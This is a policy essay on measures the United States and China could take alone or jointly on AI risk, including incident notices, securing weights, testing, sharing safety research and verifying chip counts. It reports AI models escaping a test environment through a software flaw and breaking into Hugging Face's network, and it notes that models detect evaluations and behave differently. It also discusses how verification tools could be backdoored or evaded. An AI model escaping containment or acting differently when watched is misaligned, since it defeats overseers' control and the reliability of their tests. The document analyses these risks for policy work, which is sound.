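Deciding which events deserve a notice is harder. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The Hugging Face break-in arguably doesn't meet that definition, since the company found that the intruder had reached only some internal datasets and credentials. A threshold that excludes the best-known case so far seems too high, at least for events that cross a border. Routine notices about smaller events would also keep the channel working, which Elmgren and Koh want too.

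#### When sending a notice pays

Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Beijing is certain to trace the intrusion to the United States. If Washington says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that Beijing retaliates and does 100 units of harm. If Washington notifies Beijing, the chance falls to 2 percent, which reduces the expected harm by 3 units, but the United States suffers 1 unit of harm from embarrassment and disclosed information. Giving notice therefore leaves the United States 2 units better off, whether or not China would have done the same.

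The notice is less attractive if Beijing might never have traced the accident. If the chance of being traced is t, the United States loses 5t on average by staying silent and 2 + 1 = 3 by sending a notice, so it does better to send one only when t is above 60 percent. Both governments will be tempted to report accidents that the other side would have found anyway and hide the rest. The example leaves out the harm that an early warning could prevent and the worse reaction if a hidden accident is discovered later. Both make reporting more attractive, but probably not enough to make a government report everything.

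#### Who would send it

In July, the people who could explain the attack worked at OpenAI, and a government can pass on only what a company tells it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacks a role for private companies. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because the specialists mostly work outside government while officials handle national crises. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly would also help, even without a channel to the rival.

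Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, since it already hosts the centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers, would provide technical expertise. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. These choices are not obvious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices involved in frontier AI policy, none clearly in charge, and finds a similar problem in China.

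China has begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a Chinese standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI services that September. These domestic procedures make it more likely that Beijing would know about an accident in time to report it, but they are weak evidence that it would tell Washington.

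### The record of unanswered calls

The United States and China have set up several crisis lines since 1998, and Beijing has often declined to use them. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, go through the record:

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
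| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The American defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses the call |

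Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call within hours of the shooting. The Chinese defence ministry answered that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The defence line is slow even when relations are good. Elmgren and Koh report that a caller must give 48 hours' notice.

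Much of this silence is deliberate. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders think crisis lines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, the way a seat belt encourages a driver to speed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes a Chinese scholar, Wang Xue, as writing that China refuses calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". The foundation concludes that Beijing answers only when it fears escalation, which fits the events of 2020 and 2023 fairly well. Chinese officials also avoid talking to foreigners until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days.

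A written notice avoids part of this problem because, unlike an unanswered phone call, a message about an escaped model is useful as soon as someone reads it. Freeman and McFarland favour a text line on which a junior official can confirm receipt without having to reply. China does have some quicker lines. The Jamestown Foundation counts at least six between Chinese and Indian units on their disputed border, where local commanders can talk without the 48-hour rule.

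The balloon is the more worrying precedent because it was China's. Beijing said it was a civilian craft that had blown off course. RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, criticises China for sharing information slowly while the balloon was in the air, apparently because Beijing did not think the matter was serious. If a Chinese model escaped during a quarrel over Taiwan, the United States might well hear nothing. It would be no worse off than it is today, as long as it had not come to rely on the channel.

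Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose supporting the channel with regular meetings on definitions, notification procedures and past incidents. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea, and they argue that such talks last when their scope is narrow. The model is not entirely reassuring, since China cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed them only in 2024. Talks between civilian agencies might be more likely to continue through a military crisis, but some AI accidents will be military. Lawfare gives the example of an American drone that malfunctions in the South China Sea, where Washington would want to reach the Chinese armed forces directly.

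#### Silence, false notices and spying

A channel for reporting accidents could make the unreported ones look deliberate. Suppose half of all serious intrusions by Chinese AI systems into American networks were accidents. Without a channel, an American official who traced one would put the chance of an accident at 50 percent. If Beijing normally reported four out of five accidents through a channel, the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident would fall to 17 percent. But that lower estimate is right only if Beijing has had time to find out about the intrusion. In July Hugging Face waited ten days for an explanation, and anyone who took three days of silence as proof of hostile intent would have been wrong. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing on how to ask whether an intrusion came from the other side and how long to wait for an answer.

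A government could also attack on purpose and call it an accident so that the recipient of the notice delays its defence. The recipient can still expel the intruder at once, postpone only the retaliation, and compare the notice with its own records. Investigators could have checked such a notice against the 17,000 events that Hugging Face logged.

Notices also leak information. OpenAI's disclosure revealed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A notice that described an unpatched flaw would give the recipient a way to attack anyone using the software, so the sender should tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI did. These risks stay small as long as the sender chooses what to include. If the two governments agreed to hand over full logs, answer every question or shut down the model involved, sending a notice could do the sender more harm than good, and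 each side would want proof that the other was complying.

### Defences against misuse

Unlike most measures of this kind, defences often become more valuable when the rival behaves badly. If China is careless with dangerous models, American hospitals need secure networks more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington lists better cyber and biological defences among 23 preparations for automated AI research. Its criteria include that preparations should bring benefits even if the risks from such research turn out to be low, and should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries.

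#### Patching software

A government that fixes flaws in its own networks benefits no matter what its rival does. Shared software still raises the question of who should bear the burden of repairs, but AI is making those repairs cheaper. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product. When OpenAI reported the flaw, the maker could protect all its customers, including Chinese ones.

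The larger drawback is that intelligence agencies collect unknown flaws to spy on other countries, and fixing one in widely used software stops a country's own agencies from using it as well as its rivals. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and Western security companies suspect that China's hackers benefit. The American government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. For an agency that values these flaws highly, disclosing all of them would therefore make sense only if the other side did the same, but installing patches pays off either way.

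Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve topics. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. Six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The views of thirteen people, found mostly through one diplomat's contacts, aren't conclusive, but the officials' pessimism is a reason to favour steps a country can take without talks.

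#### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening matters more as AI models improve. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists at solving laboratory problems. Someone following a model's instructions would still have to obtain the physical material.

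Terrorists can evade one country's screening by ordering from a supplier in another country, a weakness that patching does not have. Suppose half of the world's suppliers are in a country that screens, half are in one that does not, and screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. The first country would stop 45 percent of all dangerous orders if terrorists chose suppliers at random, but almost none if they knew which suppliers did not screen. If both countries screened, they would stop 90 percent regardless of which suppliers terrorists chose.

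The country can recover some of the benefit by forbidding its laboratories to buy from suppliers that do not screen, which makes an attack harder to prepare on its own soil. But a contagious disease made elsewhere would still spread. Screening costs little, so it is probably worth doing alone, but most of the possible gain depends on others joining in. This makes it partly an assurance measure.

#### Watching for disease

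Disease surveillance depends least on what the rival does. Health agencies can test waste water, travellers and hospital patients for unusual infections. Detecting an outbreak early gives them time to isolate cases and start work on a vaccine, whether the source is a weapon, a laboratory accident or an animal market. A country's own monitoring becomes more useful if another government hides an outbreak. The main cost is money, and it is usually hard to persuade a treasury to keep funding surveillance in years without an outbreak.

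### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. IFP recommends that the American military, intelligence agencies and CAISI write common guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Typical precautions include encrypting the weights, limiting how much data can leave the servers at once, and letting fewer staff copy files.

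Securing AI models appeals both to people who want to cooperate with China and to people who want to beat it. Security that keeps out criminals also hinders Chinese intelligence, so a company that secures its models reduces the risk of misuse and protects its lead, even if no one else does the same. A promise not to steal offers much weaker protection. In 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber-theft, but Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

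Security slows research. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened controls on its infrastructure and accepted a loss of "research velocity". If the delay were long enough for a company to lose its lead, it might prefer to forgo the precautions. This seems unlikely for most precautions, because a company whose weights are stolen can lose its lead anyway.

Securing a model's weights also prevents little misuse if the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, are nearly as capable. Nor does it prevent distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one and which American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing. An agreement that neither country would publish powerful models might address the problem of open weights, but it would be a conditional limit. Chinese companies have built much of their business on open weights, and one that stopped publishing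 alone would lose users to those that did not. Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it turned to GLM-5.2.

### Testing before release

In the earlier example, a country gained from testing even if its rival did not, as long as the competitive loss, d, stayed below 2. If each week of delay adds 0.25 to d, tests lasting under eight weeks would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. Before running longer tests, the country would want to know whether its rival was testing too.

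American policy in 2026 raised d, the weekly loss from delay, for American companies in particular. According to the Center for American Progress, the government used export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from its release framework. If half of d comes from losing American customers to untested Chinese products, applying the same tests to everyone who sells in the United States could cut d to about 0.125 and double the longest delay worth accepting to sixteen weeks. The actual effect would be smaller, because users can still download published weights and American companies also compete abroad.

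Testing unilaterally also protects against some dangers better than others. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restricted model in either country. If a third of the benefit in the example came from preventing misuse, and every criminal switched to a rival's model, the benefit would fall from 3 to 2. The break-even value of d would then be 1, or four weeks. The protection against accidents would remain, since the risk that a Chinese model escapes does not undo the fixes a developer has made to its own model.

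The Hugging Face incident also shows that a test at the moment of release can come too late. The more capable of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the harm happened during a test. A sensible programme would therefore cover models that companies use only internally, and would account for the danger of the tests themselves. It might also slow automated AI research, where spending a week checking an internal model could set a company back more than selling a model a week late would.

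Both countries already do some testing without a promise from the other, so each government evidently thinks that some testing is worthwhile regardless. CAISI has agreements to evaluate the main American developers' models before release. China's Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of models, though much of what these check is political content.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

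In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this agreement was hard to reach and took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing Beijing would be separating itself from Moscow.

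The sentence in the joint statement covers little beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it does not define human control. It allows either country to let AI analyse radar data, warn of an attack, recommend targets or guide a missile after launch. A president who had three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably still comply. American policy was already stricter, because the 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The joint statement does not provide for inspections, exchanges of information or a complaints procedure.

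No foreign inspector could check it in any case. The evidence would be in nuclear command software and procedures, which are among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and an official could change a setting after the inspector left.

Each side nevertheless has a strong reason to keep the promise. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch risks a nuclear war he did not choose, and the Chinese Communist Party is especially unlikely to give up personal control over its nuclear weapons. If China secretly automated its forces, the United States would be in more danger, but automating U.S. forces too would add a second source of accidents. A country therefore benefits from keeping humans in charge even if the other side does not, at least if its forces can survive a first strike.

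A country that feared losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war might calculate differently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to act. China has historically had a small arsenal and kept most warheads apart from their missiles. The Pentagon believes China is now developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack, which would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide. If those leaders came to believe a human would be too slow, the statement would become a conditional limit, with no way to detect a violation.

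#### Could a false promise still do harm?

A false promise does harm when it persuades the other side to drop a precaution. It is hard to name a precaution that the United States dropped because of the nuclear statement, since the country did not reduce its forces, warning systems or intelligence on China in return.

A less obvious danger is relying on the other side's promises. An American president who firmly believed that only a human could order a Chinese launch would be more likely to read a single stray missile as a deliberate act. It would be safer to assume that a machine might have made a mistake, whatever Beijing had promised. Likewise, officials should not conclude that China has had no accidents because it has reported none through the incident channel, or let a Chinese model run a power grid because Beijing says it tested the model. A government can plan as if the other side's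 promises were false and still benefit from carrying out its own.

Sullivan values the statement mainly as proof that the two countries can manage risks while competing. That claim is reasonable but modest, since no second round of talks followed. The statement's single sentence also took more than a year to negotiate, which suggests that governments should start on measures they can carry out alone without waiting for a joint text.

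| Measure | Payoff if one country acts alone | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Positive if the rival would probably trace the accident anyway | Governments may hide the rest, and silence may look hostile |
| Patching software | Clearly positive | Spy agencies want to keep some flaws secret |
| Screening DNA orders | Positive but limited | Terrorists can order from suppliers that do not screen |
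| Disease surveillance | Positive, even against natural outbreaks | Funding may lapse in quiet years |
| Securing model weights | Positive, especially for models well ahead of open-weight ones | It slows research and does not stop distillation |
| Testing before release | Positive if the delay is short | Long delays could cost a company its lead |
| Human control of nuclear use | Positive while forces can survive a first strike | Nobody can check it, and "control" has no definition |

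## Sharing safety research and tools with a rival

A country can also protect itself by making its rival's AI safer. A Chinese model that escapes during a test may break into American computers. If criminals steal a poorly guarded American model, they can use it to attack Chinese banks. Open-weight models cross borders even more easily. A government that tells its rival how to prevent escapes and thefts gains some protection even if the rival shares nothing in return.

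The drawback is that safety knowledge can also help the rival compete. Sharing a technique pays only if the harm it would probably prevent at home is greater than the value of any capability or secret that goes with it:

sE > cV + K

- E is the harm the sharing country expects from its rival's models
- s is the fraction of that harm the technique would prevent
- c is how much more capable the technique would make the rival's models
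- V is what the sharing country would lose if those models became twice as capable
- K is the value of any secrets it gives away

Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If no secrets are involved, the condition becomes 0.25E > 0.02V. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units if Chinese models became twice as capable (V = 100). It should then share the technique if it expects more than 8 units of harm from those models (E > 8). If the technique instead made models 2 percent safer and 25 percent more capable, the United States should share it only if it expects more than 1,250 units of harm.

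Nobody can measure safety to the nearest percent, and V is mostly guesswork, but the formula helps show which doubts matter. If China has only an even chance of using the whole technique, both sides of the condition halve and the answer stays the same. It would be worse if China always took the extra capability but used the safety part only half the time, because the threshold would then double to 16.

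### Which kinds of research are safest to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the right-hand side of this condition. The team, led from Oxford, chose four areas where cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters:

- verification mechanisms, which check claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much compute a training run used
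- protocols, meaning agreed procedures such as a common definition of an AI incident
- infrastructure, such as shared software or computers for safety research
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves

They rated each area on four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI anywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by sabotaging shared software.

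| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Opens a chance for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

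Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is also relatively safe because it confirms claims a country has already made and seldom uncovers new ways to improve a model. Evaluations are riskier, since a good test of hacking or weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier too, since it can train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one, but Bucknall and his co-authors do not advise against cooperating on either.

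The ratings are the team's judgements, and they deliberately leave out the benefits of sharing. A protocol that restates common knowledge is safe to share but may prevent little harm. An evaluation that reveals more could be the better choice if it stopped a dangerous release. The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include tests for biased answers, which are easy to share, and tests for bioweapons knowledge, which are not.

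*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, looked for concerns the two countries share. Shared concerns bear on the left-hand side of the condition because a developer is unlikely to use a safeguard against a risk it does not take seriously. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read them in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not calculate how consistently different readers had tagged the passages.

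Researchers found strong overlap between the United States and China on two risks, unreliable systems and too little transparency for users. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and several other risks, and weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about what to do. They overlapped strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside experts, moderately on testing and registering models, and weakly on legal liability.

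The moderate ratings can hide large differences. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical dangers, for example. But CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Such a test shows whether a model will produce banned text. American officials were more interested in whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. Explaining that difference to Chinese testers could be useful in itself.

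The study recommends that the two governments discuss testing for national-security dangers and keeping advanced models from non-state actors, and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. Its picture of American policy is badly out of date. The American executive branch wrote 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has revoked. Chinese practice has also changed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of frontier risks had become more similar to American and British ones.

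### Publishing alignment research

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and control research is meant to stop a system from doing harm even if alignment fails. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to declare both kinds of research a public good and commit to publishing their latest results. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers using American research would be less likely to lose control of their models. If they built the methods into open-weight models, people elsewhere who downloaded them would be safer too. The Center limits the proposal to alignment and control because of China's record of appropriating foreign technology.

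Much of this research probably meets the condition. A method for detecting when a model is hiding its intentions does little to make the model better at writing software or attracting customers. American companies already publish some such research without any promise from China, although they also do it to recruit researchers and improve their reputations.

The Center goes too far, however, when it says that better alignment and control techniques are not a long-term competitive advantage. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a counterexample, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. The method makes models behave better, but it also helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants people would pay for. It can instil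 Communist Party ideology in a Chinese company's model as easily as liberal values in an American one's. RAND also notes that interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers short of chips, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

Nobody can take back a published paper, so it makes sense to check it for uses outside safety before publication. The paper's researchers have an interest in publishing, so it makes sense for someone else to do the check.

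One recent case is mildly encouraging about whether Chinese developers would use what Americans publish. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing hacking material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filter removed only a small part of the increase. The choice of method matters because the company planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model.

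There is no public evidence that American research led Moonshot to do this. But the company accepted a small loss of capability for the sake of safety without any agreement between governments, and the Center's argument depends on developers being willing to do that.

### Sharing tests for dangerous abilities

Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control. But a test can also be used to train a model in the ability it measures. Developers often improve a model by giving it a task, checking automatically whether it succeeded, and adjusting its weights to make success more likely. An automated hacking test provides both the tasks and the checks, so ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident, would presumably help anyone who wanted to train a model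 to hack.

Even a test nobody trains on can help a rival measure progress towards a dangerous ability, and its instructions may reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the phrase into their products' standing instructions.

Both countries could avoid much of this by comparing only which dangers they test for and what result would make them delay a release, while keeping the test questions secret. Sheehan suggests sharing only broad approaches if technical details prove too risky. Engineers have also built early versions of secure computing environments that let a tester run confidential questions on someone else's model without revealing the questions. Two rival governments would still have to agree on who builds the environment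 and who can look inside it.

Some testing problems are much easier for rivals to discuss than others. One of the easier ones is that models have begun to detect when they are being evaluated, and may behave better as a result. Bengio and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which the model commented so often on being tested that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Both countries need tests that still work on such models, and a solution would probably add little to what the models can do.

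Testing each other's models directly would be far harder. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models earlier in the year. If two companies under the same government find this difficult, an exchange of unreleased models between Washington and Beijing is a long way off.

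### When a safer rival is a stronger one

A technique can make a model more useful without adding to its abilities. Bengio and colleagues call doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents. If American research helped Chinese companies remove those doubts, those companies would sell more agents, and the Chinese armed forces might trust AI with more tasks. The condition should include this loss as well as any gain in raw capability.

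Greater trust in a safer system can also cancel the safety benefit by encouraging people to take more risks. RAND compares safety techniques to seat belts and brakes that let a driver go faster. A similar fear was one reason American officials did not share nuclear locks with Pakistan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature survey, describes modelling work in which spending on safety raises overall risk because developers deploy less mature systems sooner.

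Increased use is less likely to cancel out a large safety improvement than a small one. If a technique cuts the risk of each use by 25 percent, a rival that responds with a third more risky uses faces the same total risk as before. If it cuts the risk by 90 percent, risky uses would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. Modest improvements in reliability are therefore the most doubtful thing to share. The best candidates are safeguards that prevent harm abroad without making a product much more attractive, such as better ways to contain a model during tests.

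Another argument for sharing is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this but argues that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, especially if AI progress accelerates. During those months, however, Chinese developers would be running more powerful models without the safeguard. Faster progress would increase both the value of the lead and the danger from those models, and it is unclear which would grow faster. The case for secrecy is strongest for techniques that greatly improve capability and weak for those that mainly prevent accidents.

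### What China could teach

RAND prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, because discussing them reveals little about how to build a better model. China has more experience than the United States with some of these. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. American officials could ask which reports proved useful and how quickly companies filed them. They will need to know this if companies are to supply the information for the new incident channel.

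Sheehan adds that China requires registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. More recent Chinese rules cover labels for AI-generated content and companion chatbots. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy the system, much of which exists to control speech, but he notes that Chinese officials readily borrow American ideas. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argued in the newspaper *China Daily* that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws.

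Exchanges of this kind easily meet the condition because each side gives up so little, but their benefits are probably modest. The exchanges also carry some political risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies have used international standard-setting to favour their own industries, although they regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

China also has research to offer. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several prominent Chinese scientists sat on its steering committee. The document calls safety research an area of mutual interest and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. That comparison is a little too optimistic, since the United States and China are military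 rivals. Still, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, so much sharing already happens without governments.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese documents covered the security of the systems used to build AI more than American ones did. In one report, Tencent warned about flaws in open-source software used to develop models. Such warnings look more relevant since the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in software on an internal server. The comparison between countries is rough, because the study included 13 Chinese corporate documents and only three American ones, but it suggests that Americans would have something to learn from sharing research.

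Talks can be informative even when neither side shares a technique. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about the United States the same way. Sheehan hopes, more modestly, that each side can judge whether the other understands a risk and has worked on it, since that is hard to fake through a long technical discussion. He would walk away if China offered safety work only in exchange for looser chip export controls.

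The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries more about an American company rushing out a model it can't control than about a Chinese company doing so. If so, China too has a reason to share safety techniques with its rival's companies, since it would gain from making such an accident less likely.

### Building verification tools together

Research on verification restricts neither government, and either could stop at any time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a far-reaching treaty, places American and Chinese work on verification methods early in its plan, well before the binding rules.

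Each country could do this research alone, but its rival would have little reason to trust the result. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 helped because both sides took the measurements. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar argument for AI and add that tools designed together are more likely to work with both countries' equipment.

The most obvious danger is that one side hides a backdoor in a shared tool and uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That should work fairly well for software, because anyone can read the code, but less well for chips, because a manufacturer could add something that isn't in the published design. Joint work could also reveal how a country's chips or data centres are built, so the two sides would do better to start with tools that don't depend on the details of either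 side's hardware.

A more basic worry is that a rival who helps design a check learns how to evade it. But any equipment used under a treaty would have the same problem, because the inspected country will insist on examining it first, as the nuclear treaties allowed with neutron detectors. Methods that work only while secret should be left to the intelligence agencies.

A safety technique, such as a better way to contain a model, reduces risk as soon as someone uses it, but most verification tools don't reduce risk until two governments sign an agreement that needs them. Suppose the research takes resources worth 1 unit to a country, and joint work has a 5 percent chance of making possible a limit worth 40. The research would then produce 2 units on average, a net gain of 1. If the country worked alone and its rival was less willing to accept the tools, the chance might fall to 2 percent,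 for an average net loss of 0.2. With these numbers, joint development is an assurance measure with a small downside. Some of the tools would also help a government check its own companies' claims about their models, and that benefit could easily make up for the loss.

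## Finding the chips: declared and hidden data centres

Any tool for checking a limit on AI has to start with something an inspector can find. Chips are physical objects, unlike training data and algorithms, which a developer can copy or move in minutes. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can restrict access to chips and measure their output in operations. Only a few companies make them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Most proposals therefore begin by counting chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable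 as specialised AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover gaming chips too.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job in two. Inspectors have to check that declared chips are doing only permitted work, and they have to make sure that no large stock of chips is missing from the declarations. The search for missing chips is an accounting problem:

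hidden chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − counted by inspectors

Every term is uncertain, and a small error in a large total can conceal enough chips to matter.

### Following chips from the factory

Production and sales records give a first estimate of how many chips a country has. Outsiders can collect much of this evidence from company accounts and customs data, without the country's help. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling, although customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently. It also doesn't show who has the servers now. Factory logs would be much better evidence, but a verifier would need the cooperation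 of the chip makers and of the governments that host their plants, above all Taiwan's, to get them.

A registry would track chips after they are sold. Each data-centre operator would report which chips it owns and where they are, and update the entry whenever it sold or moved one. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year. The registry would work best for new chips, which regulators could register as they left the factory. Millions of older chips are already in use, and no central body has tracked them.

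Each government would then declare its sites and totals to the other. An honest government's declaration can still be wrong if companies hide chips from it. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Moonshot as having got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. A company that did this would have a reason to hide its chips from Beijing too.

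Inspectors can test a declaration by visiting a site and looking for a random sample of the chips on the list. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals can reveal whether anyone has removed a chip. The visits need no new technology, so governments could start them almost immediately, but they would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable buildings. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never on the list.

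Remote location checks would need fewer visits. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip look further away. But someone who extracts the key can put it in a cheap device near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the keys in existing chips would withstand a determined government, and in November 2024 they expected secure replacements to take at least two years.

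### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect the heat that chips give off. Neither method needs the other country's permission, just as satellites needed none to count missile silos. AI data centres are harder to identify than silos, which have only one use, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips. A government could also put the chips inside a factory that already runs hot. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but would be unreliable for smaller ones. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

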